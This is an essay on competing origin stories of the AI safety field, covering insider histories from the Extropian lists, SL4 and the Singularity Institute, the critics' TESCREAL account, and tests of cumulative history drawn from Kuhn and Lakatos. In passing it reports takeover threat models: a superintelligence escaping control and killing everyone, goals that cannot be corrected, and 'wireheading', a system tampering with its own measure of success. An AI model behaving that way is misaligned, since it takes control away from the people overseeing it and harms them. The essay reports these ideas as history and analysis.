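# Origin Stories of AI Safety and Whether Its History Is Cumulative

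## AI safety and the question of its history

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments run institutes for it, companies employ teams for it, and academic conferences publish research on it. Its practitioners and critics still disagree about where it came from, and papers from 2025 and 2026 give quite different starting points for its history.

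Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of co-authorship, state that the field "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bostrom spent most of his career at Oxford, and Yudkowsky is a self-taught American writer on AI. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace the field further back, to "technology ethics", "science and technology studies" (the study of how societies and technologies shape each other) and "safety engineering" (the prevention of accidents in systems such as aircraft and chemical plants). Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe early concerns as "particularly prominent from the mid-2000s" and link them to worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual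 abilities.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Lin and colleagues date when the concern became prominent, and it could have begun decades earlier. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety and AI ethics together. A few lines later, when they discuss AI safety alone, they too give it "intellectual roots" in Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The remaining disagreement is about what the history is a history of. Roytburg and Miller want to measure the distance between two research communities, so they need two separate traditions. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 across technical, social, legal and philosophical work, and treat them all as one community with a long common past. Lin and colleagues want to separate accidents from deliberate attacks, and in their history they explain how the word "safety" came to cover both. None of these choices is made in bad faith. A background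 section has room for only a sentence or two on origins, and its author has to choose a starting point.

Sentences like these are origin stories, accounts of where a field began that also settle who belongs to it and what it is about. People inside the field usually begin with mailing lists and blogs from around 2000. Others begin with the cybernetics of the 1940s (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), with academic attempts to build moral reasoning into machines, or with research on bias in computer systems. Critics tend to begin with transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for instance, criticises the field by repeating an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that ties the field's intellectual roots to "a second wave of the eugenics tradition".

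### The basic concepts

Definitions of AI safety differ in scope. Lin and colleagues define it as a property of a system, which must "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions". They assign deliberate attacks to a neighbouring field, AI security. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that a narrower usage is also very common, in which the field exclusively or mainly concerns catastrophic harm from future systems. They call this the Catastrophic Conception and find it even in definitions that start out broad. The Wikipedia article on AI safety opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks".

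Whether AI safety covers any harm or only catastrophe determines much of its history. Under the broader definition, an engineer who studied plane crashes in the 1970s and a researcher who found racial bias in a credit score are both predecessors, and Yudkowsky came to the field late. Under the narrower one, the engineer and the researcher worked in related fields.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Some writers use "alignment" more loosely; Roytburg and Miller, for example, apply it to both safety and ethics research. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally grave and permanent loss. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans in practically every field.

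The intelligence explosion connects these ideas. The British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task will also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Its successor will design a better machine still, and so on. If Good was right, the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence could be short. If such a system might also have goals its makers did not intend, and nobody could then stop or correct it, a flaw in alignment becomes an existential risk.

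Every step of this argument is open to dispute, but it explains why people who accept it want the alignment work finished before the system exists. Roytburg and Miller attribute that conclusion to Bostrom, who draws it because the possible outcomes are so far apart. They report that Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and believes any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone.

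### Ten dates

The entries for 1950 and 1956 follow *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025).

- 1950: Alan Turing proposes what later writers call the Turing Test.
- 1956: John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organise the Dartmouth summer project, the usual birth date of AI as an academic field.
- 1965: I. J. Good publishes his argument about an intelligence explosion.
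- 2000: Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- 2018: The conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, now FAccT, meets for the first time.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
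- January 2025: A panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- February 2026: The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appears.

### What makes a history cumulative

A chronological list reads like a single story whether or not the people on it were working on the same thing. Those ten lines are easy to read as a story, possibly a true one, in which Turing imagines the machine, Good sees the danger, Bostrom analyses it systematically, engineers turn it into a research agenda and governments finally listen.

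A history is cumulative when later workers know the earlier work on their problem, keep it and improve on it. Historians have long been suspicious of stories that make the past look this way. The standard statement of this suspicion is *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), by the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield. The Whigs were the English party that credited itself with parliamentary government and religious liberty. Butterfield objected to historians who told the national past as progress towards those achievements, a story he called "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". According to the American Historical Association, the book was required reading for most graduate students of history for a quarter of a century.

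Butterfield objects to the method more than the politics. A historian who studies the sixteenth century with the twentieth in mind looks for likenesses. Martin Luther said things that resemble modern ideas of liberty, so the historian calls him a "root" or an "anticipation" of liberty and draws a line from him through a succession of Whigs to the present. Butterfield calls this line "merely a mental trick", but the historian forgets having drawn it and mistakes it for a line of causation.

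Abridgement makes this worse. Anyone who shortens a history has to decide what to leave out, and the easiest rule is to keep whatever matters to us now. An origin sentence in a conference paper is about as short as a history can be. Butterfield conceded that studying the past with reference to the present may in some sense be inescapable, and a history of AI safety can hardly avoid it, since the name is recent.

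Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that sciences pass through "non-cumulative" episodes in which a community replaces its shared framework, or paradigm, changing its questions and its standards for an answer along with its theories. His chapter "The Invisibility of Revolutions" attributes the common impression of steady growth to textbooks. Textbooks teach the current framework, so they have to be rewritten after each revolution, and the little history they contain mentions only past work that looks like a contribution to current problems. "Partly by selection and partly by distortion", they present earlier scientists as having worked on today's questions with today's standards. Kuhn thought this served a purpose, because students need the results far more than the wrong turnings, but it also leaves them feeling part of a tradition that never existed.

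His best example is John Dalton, the founder of chemical atomic theory. For most of the years leading up to the theory, Dalton was a meteorologist who wanted to know how water absorbs gases and how the atmosphere absorbs water. Chemists of the time mostly held that the oxygen and nitrogen in air combine chemically. This explained why air is the same throughout, since in a mixture the heavier oxygen should sink. Dalton thought air was a mixture, so its uniformity puzzled him. He thought he could explain it if he knew the relative sizes and weights of the particles, and he turned to chemistry to find them. He assumed from the start that in a truly chemical reaction atoms join one to one, or in some other simple whole-number ratio. Two chemists had recently debated the law of fixed proportions without settling it. Once chemists accepted Dalton's assumption, the law became part of what they meant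 by a compound.

Dalton later gave three incompatible accounts of how he had reached his theory, all of which make it appear that he had cared about combining proportions from an early date. According to Kuhn, that problem occurred to him only together with its solution. Dalton had brought a question from meteorology into chemistry and changed what chemists asked, but even he described this as steady progress on a chemical problem.

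It is unclear whether Kuhn's account applies to AI safety. He was describing mature sciences with settled textbooks, while AI safety is young and has no agreed textbook. But its survey articles, course readings and background sections may serve a similar purpose, and histories written by participants carry the same risk as Dalton's accounts of his own work.

Suspicion can also go too far, because a field may change nearly everything visible about itself and still be pursuing the same project. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973) treated Newton's theory of gravitation, quantum mechanics and Marxism alike as "research programmes". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is a sequence of theories that share a hard core, a few central claims that its members decline to give up. When a prediction fails, members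 instead revise or replace the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. For example, when a planet strays from its calculated path, Newtonians keep the laws of motion and gravitation and look for another body that might be pulling on it. Decades of such repairs can make the belt unrecognisable while the core stays the same.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its repairs only explain failures after the event. This standard is hard to apply to early AI safety, much of which was argument about machines that did not exist. His related idea of a problem-shift fits better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts could partly confirm scientific theories, but each problem led to sub-problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about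 drawing coloured balls from an urn. Enough of these problems had solutions that the work looked healthy to those doing it. Lakatos called this shift degenerating, but he thought a programme that solves a different problem from the one it set out to solve has done well if the new problem is more important.

### Three tests

These arguments yield three working criteria for deciding whether a stretch of AI safety's history is cumulative. None of the three writers proposed them in this form, and a historian could reasonably choose others. Their advantage is that evidence can count against them.

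*Transmission* requires that later researchers knew the earlier work. Evidence could be a citation on which the later argument depends, letters, shared employment or a debt acknowledged at the time. A resemblance, however striking, is not enough, nor is a forerunner discovered afterwards. Roytburg and Miller, for example, pair problems in the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems* with older philosophical ones. They match "negative side effects", the damage a system does on the way to its goal, with Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense. The pairing is plausible, but showing transmission would take evidence that *Concrete Problems* drew the problem from Bostrom, directly or through someone else.

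*Persistence* means that the problem stayed the same, and shared vocabulary is poor evidence of that. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element because his words come close to the modern ones, but Kuhn points out that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional notion to argue that elements don't exist. In Lakatos's terms, a problem persists through changes to the protective belt but not through changes to the core.

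The difficulty is deciding how broadly to state the problem. Almost everyone since Turing has worked on it if the problem is making powerful machines do what people want, but almost nobody has if it is keeping a program's goals fixed while it rewrites its own code. A fair statement would describe an aim that both earlier and later researchers would have accepted as their own, and would exclude some of the other research of their day.

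*Retention* means that results were carried forward. A theorem, method, distinction or known dead end counts as retained if later work would be worse off without it. A rejected idea also counts if later researchers can still give the reasons for rejecting it, but not if people simply stopped discussing it or had to rediscover it. Kuhn gives another example from chemistry. The phlogiston theory, which explained burning by a substance that escapes from the burning material, also offered an explanation of why metals are so alike. When Lavoisier's chemistry replaced it, chemists lost that explanation and, for a long time, stopped asking the question.

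The tests can give different results for the same episode. Newton knew Galileo's work on falling bodies and kept his theorem, so the episode passes the tests of transmission and retention. But it fails the persistence test, because Newton credited Galileo with showing what a constant force of gravity does, when Galileo had scarcely discussed forces. When two people arrive at the same problem independently, there is persistence without transmission. A stretch of history is cumulative in the full sense only if it passes all three tests. Failing the persistence test isn't necessarily a criticism of the later work, since by Lakatos's standard the new problem may have been the better one to work on.

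## The account that begins with internet communities around 2000

People who took part in the early debates about superintelligence usually begin the history of AI safety with a mailing list that the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, opened in 1991. Members came to include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's book about people who study catastrophic risks. They discussed freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, nanotechnology and AI.

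The novelist Vernor Vinge gave them a theory to argue about in a 1993 essay that popularised Good's intelligence explosion. He called its result the "singularity", a point beyond which machines cleverer than people make the future impossible to predict. Yudkowsky had met the idea in one of Vinge's books and later recalled knowing at once that he would spend his life on it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, an Extropian since 1991, collected comments on Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky thought one contributor, Max More, underestimated how different an AI would be from a person, and started writing a long document called "Coding a Transhuman AI".

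In February 2000 Yudkowsky opened his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", because he ranked future technologies by how much they startle people and wanted a place to discuss the most startling ones. Gordon Worley, a member, recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the main topic was AGI, and that members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default.

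That May, at a gathering of people interested in nanotechnology, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. The three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on Issa Rice's wiki Timelines, gives the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

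### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a powerful AI whose goals benefit humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail once the AI improved. He also told designers to assume they could not restrain the system by force, which left only the AI's own goals to rely on.

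A list of rules would not be enough, because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. If a Dexter programs the traffic computer to keep right, and right turns out to be the dangerous side, people will keep dying. A computer given the goal of reducing accidents can check the facts and switch to the left. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to correct moral errors in the same way. He wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had got it wrong, and would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better approach.

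He was describing an ideal, before any trade-offs, but nearly 150 pages on design follow. Two of the proposals show how he hoped to approach that ideal. Under "external reference semantics", the AI treats the goals its programmers gave it as an approximation to something outside itself, so it can be mistaken about its goals and correct them. Under "causal validity semantics", the AI also examines where those goals came from and should discount any that resulted from a typing error or a programmer's misunderstanding.

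Yudkowsky considered a sceptic who imagines asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He replied that the example only works because everyone who hears it knows that this is unfriendly, and that an AI with the same understanding might need no compromises in its design. The obvious objection is that an AI could understand what people would call unfriendly and still have no reason to avoid it. In the design chapters, Yudkowsky tries to give the AI such a reason.

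*Creating Friendly AI* is more about how an AI should hold its goals than about what those goals should be. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which Yudkowsky circulated in May 2004 under the earlier title "Collective Volition", addresses the second question. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were, and that it should act where those wishes agree. Programmers, including Yudkowsky himself, should not write their own values into it. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background, but added that he was barred from programming any such preference directly into a Friendly AI.

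### The blogs and the Oxford institute

Much of the group's next work seemed to have little to do with AI. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that humanity might get only one chance. Nobody can set off a series of intelligence explosions and see which one goes well, so the people working on the problem have to reason correctly in advance, and people reason badly. In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about bad reasoning. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on probability, cognitive biases, ethics, quantum mechanics and AI, and in February 2009 he used the posts to start LessWrong, a group blog on the same themes.

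AI was a recurring topic. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected more gradual change. In 2009 Yudkowsky began posting on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought building a Friendly AI raised problems that existing theories could not handle. The discussion led to a workshop and another mailing list. In its review of 2009, the Institute described LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment.

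Bostrom meanwhile brought the subject into academia. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, with Bostrom as director. According to Ough, the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned to AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance. Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the book's subject. *Superintelligence* (2014) argued for solving alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and in this account the rest of the world then began to take notice.

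### Three tellings

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the most detailed of the early insider histories in 2012, while he was the Institute's executive director. He starts with the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 warning that people were building their own successors, and continues through science fiction, Turing, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. His "modern era" begins with Vinge and the mailing lists, and he then follows Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom. He gives academic machine ethics a paragraph, noting a communication gap between its literature and the literature on AI risk.

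Muehlhauser acknowledges that he has skipped many important events and people, asks readers to supply them, and apologises for giving Yudkowsky more space because the two work together. He also mentions in passing that people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory discussed these questions before the mailing lists existed, but that nobody recorded the conversations because the web was not yet popular. This is a serious limitation, because a historian who relies on written records such as mailing list archives may find a beginning in the 1990s whether or not there was one.

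Worley tells the story of a group of friends. He covers the chat channel where SL4 members spent their evenings, the group houses and parties in Berkeley, the quarrels about who was really rational, and the arrival of effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The ideas are mostly in the background. He says the Singularity Institute started "somewhere along the way", and he does not name the book that made people take AI safety seriously. He warns that he has probably forgotten a lot, that his dates are fuzzy and that his story is only "one facet". Because he was an ordinary member, his account is useful evidence of what people on the lists talked about, though it is poor evidence of when they changed their minds.

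The *Timeline of AI safety*, also on Timelines, divides the history into five periods. Until 1950 there is only fiction, such as the story of the Golem. Scientists take up the subject between 1950 and 2000. Organisations with close ties to transhumanism appear between 2000 and 2012. From 2013 to 2022 the field becomes mainstream and separates from transhumanism. The last period starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The page opens with a broad definition, "reducing risks from artificial intelligence", but none of the period summaries mentions fairness research or safety engineering.

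The page's criteria for inclusion, which it describes as partial, change at the year 2000. The timeline is meant to cover earlier fiction and speculation as fully as possible, but from then on it is more selective and favours commentary that was notable or changed the discussion in particular communities. The Golem is therefore included because it resembles a later worry, while LessWrong is included because it influenced people. Anyone who reads straight down the page will see a single line of development across that change. To pass the test of transmission, the entries from before 2000 need separate evidence that someone later knew of and used them.

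The three histories agree on the order of events after 1991, from mailing lists to an institute, blogs and a famous book. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on the same circle of people. Muehlhauser ran the Institute, and Worley lived with Michael Anissimov, its advocacy director from 2004. The timeline supports the relevance of several older books, including two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, by citing a 2013 blog post in which the Institute listed them as earlier work.

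### The case for starting here

The best reason to begin in 2000 is that someone started working on the problem full-time that year. In 1970, Good hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications of superintelligence and the safeguards against it by 1980, and he called for an association to do so. Muehlhauser finds no such association before the Extropy Institute of 1991 or the Singularity Institute of 2000. Isolated warnings appear in almost every decade, but a field needs people who read each other's work and keep returning to the question. By this standard, the field began with the Singularity Institute, and Good was a forerunner.

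The people also stayed. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians to SL4, the Institute and the blogs, and in 2025 he was still writing about the same danger. Sandberg and Drexler went from the Extropians to Bostrom's institute and remained until Oxford closed it in April 2024. Worley followed the conversation through every change of venue for more than twenty years. According to his memoir, the conversation was not entirely "unbroken", because the chat channel died out and there was a lull before Overcoming Bias. People who drifted away in those years are also less likely to write memoirs. Still, transmission within the group is about as well documented as it could be. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that Bostrom's forthcoming book would bring together much of the published and unpublished work that researchers at the two institutes had done in the past decade.

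They also had a subject of their own. Muehlhauser lists nine problems that *Creating Friendly AI* took up and that the academic literature on machine ethics had left mostly untouched:

- AI that radically improves itself
- AI as an existential risk
- "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to intervene
- the relation between the content of an AI's goals, how it acquires them and how it organises them
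- "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of succeeding
- "subgoal stomp", in which a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve
- external reference semantics
- causal validity semantics
- selective support, meaning that funders and governments should favour safer technologies over more dangerous ones

The list shows that Yudkowsky's document was about something different from most academic work of the time, but it is weaker evidence that the problems were new. Muehlhauser compares the document only with machine ethics, and his own chronicle quotes Minsky in 1984 on programs that enhance their own abilities and might put their goals ahead of ours. At least two of the nine items are also Yudkowsky's own solutions, under names he gave them, and other researchers could hardly have worked on "causal validity semantics" before he coined the term.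 Yudkowsky mainly made the treatment longer and more systematic, giving most of a book to a danger that Minsky had covered in a few paragraphs.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that people defer too much to Yudkowsky's forecasts, but it accepts much of this account, describing him and Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising concern about AI risk. The essay appeared on a forum for effective altruists, so the concession comes from a community close to Yudkowsky's.

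### Links to the laboratories

The insider account also has a documented connection to the companies that later built the most capable systems. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it set up an ethics board. Timelines reports only a belief that Legg and Hassabis influenced that decision, together with Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two technology investors who had been among the Institute's main funders.

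Legg had also argued with Yudkowsky directly in 2008, in the comments under one of Yudkowsky's essays, where he objected to the plan of solving Friendliness before building a powerful AI. He thought that researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so they were unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that the two could not be separated, because he saw "Do the right thing" as the AI itself, not a module to add later.

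The link to OpenAI is partly a book, *Superintelligence*, which Sam Altman called the best thing he had seen on the subject. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December OpenAI announced its founding, with Altman and Musk among its backers. Dario Amodei, who later worked there and then co-founded its competitor Anthropic, was on a 2011 phone call between Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, about the Institute's work.

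These records show that founders of the laboratories knew the insiders' arguments, but not that the arguments led them to start the laboratories, since ambitious engineers had other reasons to build AI. The records also make it harder to describe safety as a field that influenced the industry from outside. Legg knew the case for solving Friendliness first, disagreed with it and went on to build AI. In doing so, he was closer to the Singularity Institute's original aim in 2000 than the Institute itself was by 2010.

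### What the Institute first set out to do

Muehlhauser writes that Atkins, Stoeckel and Yudkowsky talked in May 2000 about an organisation "specializing in AI safety". Yudkowsky remembers his aims of the time differently. He recalls in the essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand right and wrong better than people could. If that were true, there would be no alignment problem and delay would only postpone a better world, so his strategy up to 2000 was to get any superintelligence as fast as possible. He favoured trying every method at once in an open-source version of the Manhattan Project.

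Yudkowsky's first doubts led him to add friendliness to the AI's design, but he went ahead with the plan to build it. By his own account, he began working out how to give an AI a morality around 2000. This was insurance against the possibility, which he then thought unlikely, that there was no objective morality for a superintelligence to discover. The dates on Timelines fit this account. Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000, and in July 2001, a month after *Creating Friendly AI*, the Institute launched a programming language called Flare as a tool for writing a superhuman AI.

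Yudkowsky broke with his earlier approach in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and realising what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had accepted for some time that AI could be dangerous but had never felt that the danger applied to him, like a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't wear a seat belt. "I knew I had to stop," he writes. He resolved to say that he was not ready and did not know how to build the AI. This lowered his standing among AGI researchers, who respected people with code or at least a plan to write some.

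This account needs some caution. Yudkowsky wrote it six years afterwards, for a series of essays on irrational belief that draws its examples from his own past (collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* in Yudkowsky, 2017). A sharp turning point makes such a lesson more effective. Kuhn's example of Dalton, who misremembered how he reached his own theory, is a reason to check such memories against documents. In this case, the documents suggest a more gradual change. As early as September 2000, Yudkowsky marked large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete, partly because of "fundamental shifts in AI strategy". In April 2003, after the break, he was still looking for "extremely bright programmers", though the Institute cancelled Flare that year. On the main point, however, his account is credible, because it is much less flattering than Muehlhauser's version and the early documents support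 it.

The Institute's stated aim continued to change in its later tax forms. In 2007 its purpose became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI and to foster a community of researchers. The 2010 form added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013 the aim was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and building such an intelligence had dropped to the last of four items, to be done "as necessary". Since 2023 the Institute has called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human intelligence.

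Whether the insider account passes the test of persistence across these years depends on how one states the problem. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked how to give a self-improving AI goals that are good for people, and the Institute pursued recognisably the same question for the next two decades. The organisation of July 2000 is harder to fit. Its founders wanted a Friendly AI, but mainly they wanted an AI soon, and they probably would not have accepted the Institute's present aim as their own. If AI safety means work intended to prevent harm, *Creating Friendly AI* is a better starting point than the founding of the Institute a year earlier.

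Yudkowsky has since disowned *Creating Friendly AI*, which this account counts as the field's first long work on its subject. It dates from June 2001, and he later told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to share his name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". This doesn't necessarily fail the standard of retention, since a rejected idea still counts if people remember why they rejected it, and Yudkowsky explained at length what had been wrong with his early strategy. A blanket warning about the date of a text is less useful, because a later researcher can't learn from it which of the nine problems were badly posed and which of the proposed solutions failed.

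The insider histories can obscure reversals like this one. Muehlhauser leaves it out. Worley remembers Yudkowsky arguing on SL4 that AGI was dangerous by default, and being preoccupied with building a Friendly AI from about the start of the list. Worley is probably right about the list's later years, but when SL4 opened in early 2000, Yudkowsky was still advocating the fastest possible route to superintelligence.

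### The works that Yudkowsky did not cite

In January 2006 Yudkowsky explained that his paper on AI and global risk cited so little because, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite." Muehlhauser, though a colleague, complains that Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* was disorganised, invented terms where standard ones existed and hardly cited anything relevant. He names 34 works that it could have cited. The document's table of contents supports his criticism. Its guide to relevant literature, which includes fiction and films, fits on two pages, while the glossary takes up more than forty.

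The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Muehlhauser's list covers relevant works in AI, philosophy and psychology, including general textbooks such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard introduction to AI, while Yudkowsky was talking about major works on one topic. But several titles on the list still fit his narrower description. In an interview for Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how difficult it would be to control machines cleverer than people and align their goals with ours. In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop software agents from causing harm while carrying out instructions. Good wrote on the subject at least three times besides his famous paper.

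By 2006 there were newer works as well. Timelines lists Bill Hibbard's *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) and the legal scholar Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004), which discusses the risks of AGI at some length. Arguably none of these was a major work on exactly Yudkowsky's problem, but it is hard to argue that there was nothing to cite.

A defender of the insider account can use this to support it. If Yudkowsky had not read the earlier authors, or had found nothing in them worth using, then he did not inherit the problem from them, and 2000 was a fresh start. This is a good argument, but it contradicts the line of descent that Muehlhauser draws from Butler through Turing and Minsky to the mailing lists. It also suggests that the newcomers may have spent time rediscovering what others had already worked out.

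Good's intelligence explosion is an exception, since Vinge had taken it up and Yudkowsky knew Vinge's work well. Muehlhauser shows no similar link to Yudkowsky for Fredkin, or for Weld and Etzioni. Muehlhauser added them to the story in 2012, eleven years after *Creating Friendly AI*.

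## Critical accounts that begin with transhumanism

Many critics of AI safety, like its participants, begin its history with the Extropians, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and they cite many of the same essays and mailing lists. Participants say these were a few enthusiasts for future technology who noticed a danger in it and set out to prevent it, but the critics say the enthusiasm never went away and the talk of danger helped it spread.

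At least one of these critics, the philosopher Émile Torres, spent ten years in these circles and worked largely on AI safety. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast by Hendrix (2024), Torres says that the field of AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement".

### Seven movements under one label

TESCREAL is Torres's acronym for seven movements. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the full argument in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, where they ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Globaia, in a digest of the article, describes the movements roughly as follows.

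| Movement | Dates from | Central belief |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to go beyond their biological limits |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, with the help of free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word), 2005 (a bestseller by Ray Kurzweil) | Self-improving AI will soon cause a rupture in human history |
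| Cosmism | 2010 | Sentient machines and uploaded minds should spread through the universe and remake it |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today |

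Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their article, explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism and its offshoots in this second wave.

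The biologist Julian Huxley is the link between transhumanism and eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The other six movements in the TESCREAL bundle share ideas and members with transhumanism, so Gebru and Torres conclude that the whole bundle descends from first-wave eugenics.

They also argue that the old attitudes survived. According to Globaia, they cite messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. They point out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than others. They describe a metric the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people, under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points.

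Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements expect either a paradise or a catastrophe, and that AGI can bring about both. They see today's attempt to build AGI as a new version of the eugenicists' wish for a superior being. They add that a system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can design tests to show which uses are safe. Building it also consumes enormous resources, and the damage falls mostly on marginalised groups.

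They count AI safety as part of this project. They argue that a company presenting AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while releasing unsafe products, concentrating power and avoiding responsibility for harm it has already caused. They recommend building systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

Much of the early part of this argument is documented history. Huxley held both roles, the movements shared many members, and Bostrom included dysgenic pressures on his list. The evidence is weaker for the claim about what drives the AGI race, which is an inference about motive. Torres told Hendrix that Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they had absorbed the movement's belief that superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history. Legg's contact with the Singularity Institute is well documented, but it doesn't show why he helped found DeepMind.

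Torres also said that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now", but was not sure whether the article makes that claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with Good having published his argument in 1965, more than twenty years before the first Extropians. The article is more careful. According to Jaiswal, it concedes that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these views, and that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these ideologies.

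### What the origin of an idea can prove

Even if the whole genealogy is correct, the danger could still be real. Whether a machine can design a better machine, and whether people could then correct its goals, depends on facts about machines, and transhumanism is not a premise in any step of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Similarly, Galton founded eugenics, but he also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and his critics can use those ideas because the ideas work.

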